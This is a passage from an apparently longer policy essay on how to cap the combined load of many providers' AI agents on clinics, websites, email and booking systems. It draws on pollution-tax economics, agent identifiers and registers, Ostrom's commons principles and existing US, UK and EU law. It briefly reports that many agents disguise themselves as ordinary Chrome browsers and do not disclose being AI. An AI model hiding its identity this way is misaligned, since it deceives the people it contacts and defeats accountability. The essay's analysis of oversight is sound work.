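However, Cloudflare has been moving away from charging for each fetch. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling a crude measure of value, since an AI company may fetch one page once and cite it in thousands of answers, and fetch another repeatedly without using it. In July 2026 the company began to turn Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use", which pays publishers when their work appears in an answer. This is a sensible way to pay writers but does little to protect a server. The flight-finding agent might make all 33,600 searches and owe nothing for results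 it didn't use. Conroy also reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. A charge per fetch would discourage this directly, whereas Cloudflare hopes to reduce it by telling crawlers which pages have changed.

There is little evidence that paid crawling works. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but some of those predate Pay Per Crawl, and the figure doesn't show how many crawlers pay for access or whether traffic fell. They write that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the revenue publishers have lost. The article is Cloudflare's own account of its product, and the company has no obvious reason to understate the results.

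Wikimedia instead charges for faster and more reliable delivery of Wikipedia's text, which anyone may reuse for free. Companies that need the text in bulk and up to date can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, which opened in 2021. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 Wikimedia also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. In the 2023–24 financial year the service brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2% of the foundation's revenue. It is unclear how much scraping it has prevented. The free channels remain open, and some scrapers ignore even the free bulk files, so only companies that value convenience quite highly will pay.

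### Who would lose from a toll

The web has been useful partly because anyone could read, index or copy a page without asking. If most sites start to charge, student projects, libraries and small search engines will have to pay as well as large AI companies. Chowdhury proposes a file called terms.txt in which each site can set different terms for different purposes. In the sample file, training crawlers pay a fifth of a cent per article and archives pay nothing. The system runs on the site's own server and adds less than a millisecond to each request. But crawler operators can still lie in a signed statement of purpose, and scrapers that don't sign can still pretend to be people.

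Default settings may matter more than prices. Chowdhury describes Cloudflare's plan to block training crawlers and agents by default, from 15 September 2026, on any page with advertising on the new domains it takes on. Owners can change the setting, but many won't, and a person whose agent can't open a page is unlikely to find out why. One company's choice could therefore close much of the new web to agents, including those making a single harmless visit for one user.

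Tolls also fall mainly on companies that sites can block without losing much traffic. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, and it supplies about 88% of websites' referral visits, according to Weiss and colleagues. A site that blocks that crawler or tries to charge it risks disappearing from search results (The Next Web, 2026). Google can therefore keep reading content for free that smaller rivals have to pay for.

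Charges for contacting people also favour those who can pay, as selling permits would. A 50-cent bond is trivial for a sales department that expects to earn $100 from each reply, but someone who is out of work and applies for 200 jobs would have to put up $100 and might lose most of it. The charge is still correct in Pigou's sense, because a recipient's time is worth the same whoever sends the message. Giving everyone 20 free messages a month would help the job applicant, but it would also let an operator with 10,000 accounts send 200,000 free messages a month.

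## Who can limit the total when many providers contribute to it?

A provider that limits its agents' calls to a clinic usually has to guess how many other agents are calling. The limit in the earlier example allowed 125 calls between 8am and 4pm, which left about half of the receptionists' time for everyone else. If ten providers each adopt that limit, their agents can make 1,250 calls a day to a clinic that can answer 240. The providers could split the 125 calls equally, but then a provider with most of the customers would turn people away while its rivals' shares went unused. Agents that run on freely downloadable models could also call the clinic without using any provider's share.

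### Charging every farm for the whole river

Economists have studied a similar problem with farms. An inspector can measure how much fertiliser ends up in a river, but can't afford to measure what runs off each field. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* explains that a tax on each polluter's emissions can't work when nobody can observe them. It lists alternatives, including taxes on inputs, random fines and charges based on total pollution.

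Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed a charge of the last kind. A 1985 version of the paper describes it in full. Farm i pays tᵢ(x − s), where x is the measured amount of pollution and s is the target, plus a fixed penalty kᵢ whenever x is above s. When x is below s, the first part is negative, so the farm receives money. The regulator can use either part alone or both.

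Suppose two farms each let 30 kilograms of nitrate a week run into a river, and each kilogram does $10 of damage. Cutting x kilograms costs farm A x²/2 dollars and farm B x² dollars, so the next kilogram costs A about $x and B about $2x. It is worth cutting until the next kilogram costs $10, so A should cut 10 kilograms and B five, which leaves 45 running into the river. If the regulator sets the threshold s at 45 kilograms and the tax rate t at $10 per kilogram for both farms, each farm saves $10 in tax for every kilogram it cuts. Each then chooses the right amount without inspections, and neither owes any tax when the total is 45 kilograms.

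Each farm pays for the whole excess, so one extra kilogram costs the two farms $20 in total, although it does only $10 of damage. If they split the bill instead, each farm would save only $5 for each kilogram it cut, so A would cut five kilograms and B two and a half, leaving 52.5 in the river. Segerson avoids this free-riding by not requiring the farms' combined payments to equal the damage. The fixed penalty can give the same incentive. If cutting one more kilogram lowers the chance of missing the target by two percentage points, a farm facing a $500 penalty saves $10 on average by cutting it.

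Under this scheme, a storm that washes another six kilograms of nitrate into the river costs each farm $60, whatever the farms did. The regulator also has to know what cuts cost, how much damage the nitrate does and how each farm affects the river. And if the two farms cooperate, each kilogram they cut saves them a combined $20, so they cut 30 kilograms instead of 15. The regulator then pays each of them $150, although the extra cuts cost more than they were worth. Millock and Salanié found in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that charges like this are severely constrained when the regulator doesn't know how far polluters cooperate.

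Governments have tried related policies. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) gives two examples from Florida. Land taxes in the Everglades rise if total phosphorus doesn't fall, and dairies near Lake Okeechobee pay a tax if the water doesn't meet quality goals.

### What would the regulator measure for agents?

The total is easiest to measure for a website, because its server already records the load and how long visitors wait. A clinic could measure time on hold, or the number of appointments that stay empty after late cancellations. For email, a mailbox company could count unsolicited messages in a random sample of accounts. But people and ordinary spammers would have sent many of those messages, and AI providers would have to pay for them, much as the farms pay for the storm. Prasad and colleagues used unused phone lines to count robocalls, but this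 method would miss most agents' calls, because an agent looks up the number of a real business.

Segerson's charge might work for ten large providers. If each pays $5 for every agent call above a city's target, whichever provider's agent made it, a provider that prevents 1,000 calls saves $5,000, just as it would if the regulator could count its calls directly. But if the total is 1,000 calls over the target, the ten providers together pay $50,000 for $5,000 of harm.

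Someone who runs a single agent saves $5 if it makes one fewer call, while ordinary variation of 200 calls a day can change the bill by $1,000. Karp points out that polluters who think they can't affect the total, such as car drivers, will treat the tax as a fixed cost and change nothing. Agents' users are in much the same position. Anyone running a downloaded model at home would probably never get a bill.

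The enormous differences in size among AI providers may also matter. Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009) found in laboratory experiments that the mix of large and small firms changed how groups responded to such charges, although in theory it shouldn't. The scheme would suit a few providers whose agents all use one booking platform better than it would suit the whole internet. With so few providers, large payments might not be a problem. Karp showed that if the regulator raises the rate for as long as the total exceeds the target, a few large firms can end up paying less than under individual charges, because each has a stronger reason to keep the rate down.

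### Identifiers, registers and shared counts

The alternative is to make each contribution visible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes binding an agent to a person or company that answers for it, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. Those who deal with the agent wouldn't have to learn the person's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when there is a good reason. The paper also proposes giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, called an agent ID. According to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), IDs are most justified when a system makes payments or contacts real people.

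Linking an agent to a responsible party matters more for limiting a total than giving the agent an ID, because an operator can get around a limit on each ID by starting more copies.

Few agents are easy to identify today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of 30 agents published a stable name and a range of internet addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI.

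Governments have started to work on standards and registers for agents. The US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 (*AI Identity*, 2026). China's internet regulator wants a central platform where anyone can look up an agent's developer and capabilities (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register a code for an agent acting on their behalf (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first each person could register only one agent and companies couldn't register any, and that experts fear security risks. A register like this can show whose agent phoned a clinic, but it doesn't limit how many clinics the agent phones.

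*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to trace an agent to its session without permanent identifiers. An authorised body puts a distinctive string, such as RMA-7T4Q19, where the agent will read it, then asks the provider to search its logs from a narrow period for that string. In tests, this almost always found the right session when the operator wasn't trying to hide.

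The method traces one agent at a time, but it could perhaps measure a total. If a clinic's phone greeting included a code for one hour, every provider could search its logs for the code and report only the number of matches. Adding those numbers would give the clinic a count of its agent callers without identifying any of them. The count would leave out agents that use privately run models or providers that keep no logs.

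A shared do-not-contact register would let recipients opt out once instead of with every provider, but its contents would have to stay secret. In 2004 America's Federal Trade Commission advised against a do-not-email list, partly because spammers could use it as a list of working addresses. A safer register would reveal only whether a particular address is on it, although spammers could still use it to test guesses.

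Providers could also share one bucket of permits for each clinic, run by an independent service. An agent would need a permit before calling, whichever company served its model. Complaints could go to the same service, which could ask all the providers at once about a jammed line. Chan and colleagues note that nobody monitors agents that people run on their own computers, so reports from the people these agents contact may be the only evidence about them.

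### Would shared rules last?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom listed eight design principles that long-lived commons tend to share. An arrangement built on identifiers, registers and shared counts would meet some of them:

| Principle | How well agents would fit |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Poorly, since anybody can download a model and start calling |
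| Rules that suit local conditions | Well if each clinic sets its own limit, badly if all get the same one |
| A say for those whom the rules affect | Poorly so far, since clinics and editors have little part in writing technical standards |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Well, if an independent service does the counting |
| Penalties that start small | Well, since a service can tighten a limit before it bans anyone |
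| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Unclear, because somebody would have to set them up |
| Freedom to organise without interference | Uncertain, because of competition law |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | Well, with limits for a business, a booking platform and a country |

Ten providers know one another and deal with each other repeatedly, so they are much more likely to keep an agreement than a million strangers with agents. But herders who ruin a pasture lose their own grazing, while a provider loses very little when a clinic's phone line jams. The providers would have little reason to respect the clinic's limit unless it had some power over them, such as the ability to block them all.

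Competition law makes cooperation harder. If rival companies agree how many calls each business may receive, they are agreeing to restrict what they sell, which may violate American and European law. Shared counts could also reveal how much business a rival does with a hotel chain. Both risks are smaller if the recipient chooses the limit and the independent service tells each provider only whether a permit is available. Providers would probably still want a regulator's approval first.

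That service would learn which clinics, lawyers and charities every provider's agents contact, so it should receive destinations and counts but no users' names. Identifiers are a more serious concern because, as Chan and colleagues warn, losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing. Someone whose agent contacts a newspaper about their employer has good reason to want the agent to identify only its provider.

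### Laws that already limit automated volume

The CAN-SPAM Act, the American law on commercial email, took effect in 2004. It requires honest headers, a postal address and a way to opt out, but it sets no limit on volume and lets companies email strangers without permission. Spam was still very costly when Rao and Reiley wrote about it in 2012. The Act covers emails whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something. This includes an agent's offer to fact-check an article for $20, but not a thank-you note to Rob Pike or a customer's enquiry to a removal firm. It is also unclear whether someone who opts out of emails from one iLands agent has opted out of emails from the other 77,507.

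The rules on automated phone calls are stricter. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers generally need consent before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Some callers, such as charities, can make these calls to a home landline without consent, but only three times in 30 days. The rules mostly don't cover office landlines, though, and a business that advertises a mobile number has arguably agreed to calls about its work.

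One provision of the Act almost exactly fits the clinic's problem. It forbids using an autodialler to tie up two or more of a business's lines at once. However, the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that an autodialler has to use a random or sequential number generator, whereas an agent looks up the number it calls. Even if agents counted as autodiallers, 400 unrelated callers might each tie up only one line, which the provision doesn't forbid.

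America's Do Not Call Registry lists about 250 million phone numbers. Complaints about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, although automated calls are still very common. The registry covers sales calls to personal numbers, so a clinic can't use it to refuse calls from patients' agents.

The BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a ticket seller's technical controls on how many tickets one buyer can get. The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, against three New York brokers that it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets, and didn't bring another until 2025. The Act should apply to an agent that breaks a four-ticket limit, but it doesn't stop a million agents from each trying to buy two tickets in the same second.

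A New York law in force since February 2025 bars outside services from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. The law targets resellers, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works. It probably doesn't cover an agent that books for its own user, even one that holds three tables and cancels two, because the agent sells nothing.

Britain's driving-test rules do more to limit the total, because a learner can hold only one booking and, since spring 2026, can change it only twice. Those limits still apply when a learner uses an agent. The rules now also require learners to book the test themselves, and it is less clear whether a learner who lets an agent fill in the form has done so. The rules don't limit how often an agent checks for cancellations. DVSA's early results, given above, are mixed.

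In November the heads of four British regulators told ministers that existing law applies to personal AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026). But a law can apply to agents without limiting how much they do.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to add up the small burdens from several companies' agents. It does require companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which could make agents easier to count. Its public register covers the high-risk uses listed in an annex, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents probably fall outside that annex. The Act's definition of systemic risk looks more promising, because it mentions a model's reach and harms that can spread at scale. But each company assesses its own model, and the Act's code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks,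 manipulation and loss of control.

### Could a tax do it?

A tax would apply to every provider in a country, and the tax office already knows how to collect it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen consider taxes on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), computing power, electricity and profits. They list eight kinds of harm that AI may impose on others, from higher electricity bills to catastrophic risk, but the list doesn't include unwanted contact, overloaded websites or crowded booking systems. The closest item is the time people spend checking false content, which Faivre and Cen describe as diffuse and hard to trace to particular outputs.

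A tax on tokens, like a tax on fertiliser, charges for an input instead of the harm. Suppose writing an email takes 2,000 tokens and reading it costs the recipient 14 cents. A tax that added 14 cents to that email would add $140 to a programming task that uses two million tokens and bothers nobody. If ordinary software then sent the email to 500 people, the tax would still be 14 cents, but the harm would be $70. Companies could also avoid the tax by running their own models or moving the work abroad.

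A tax on each automated call or email would track the harm much more closely. But Faivre and Cen note that a gallon of water matters more in a dry region. Similarly, a call does more harm on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet afternoon, so a single rate would be wrong for most calls. Faivre and Cen also expect AI companies to lobby more effectively than the scattered people a tax is meant to help, which seems especially likely when each person loses only a few seconds a day.

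Taxes look more useful here for raising money. A small levy on providers could pay for the independent counting service, and the levy's rate wouldn't have to match the harm of any particular act.

### Who is best placed to act?

| Institution | What it can see | What it can enforce | Whose interests it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own agents' acts, but not its rivals' | Immediate limits on its own agents | Its customers and shareholders |
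| Recipient | The total that arrives, but often not who sent it | Refusal of calls, emails and page requests | Its own, so it may also turn away useful agents |
| Standards body | Very little, unless it runs a shared count | Nothing, unless companies or laws adopt its standards | Mostly the companies that take part |
| Government | What it measures or orders others to report | Rules for everyone in its territory, usually slowly | The public's, subject to lobbying |

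No single institution can both see the total and make every provider respond to it, so the work must be divided. Recipients should set the limits, because they know what they can handle. A standards body could define how an agent requests a permit, and providers could refuse any act without one. Governments would then mainly need to approve the cooperation and make reluctant providers join.

Agents on downloaded models would still be outside this system, but somebody must supply them with a phone number, a mailbox or an internet connection. Phone and email companies can see traffic from every kind of model, and email companies already limit senders on their users' behalf. Requiring large phone companies to enforce a clinic's limit would therefore restrict some agents that no AI provider can. The phone companies would first have to recognise automated callers, and a mistake could block a call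 from a patient who phoned without using an agent.
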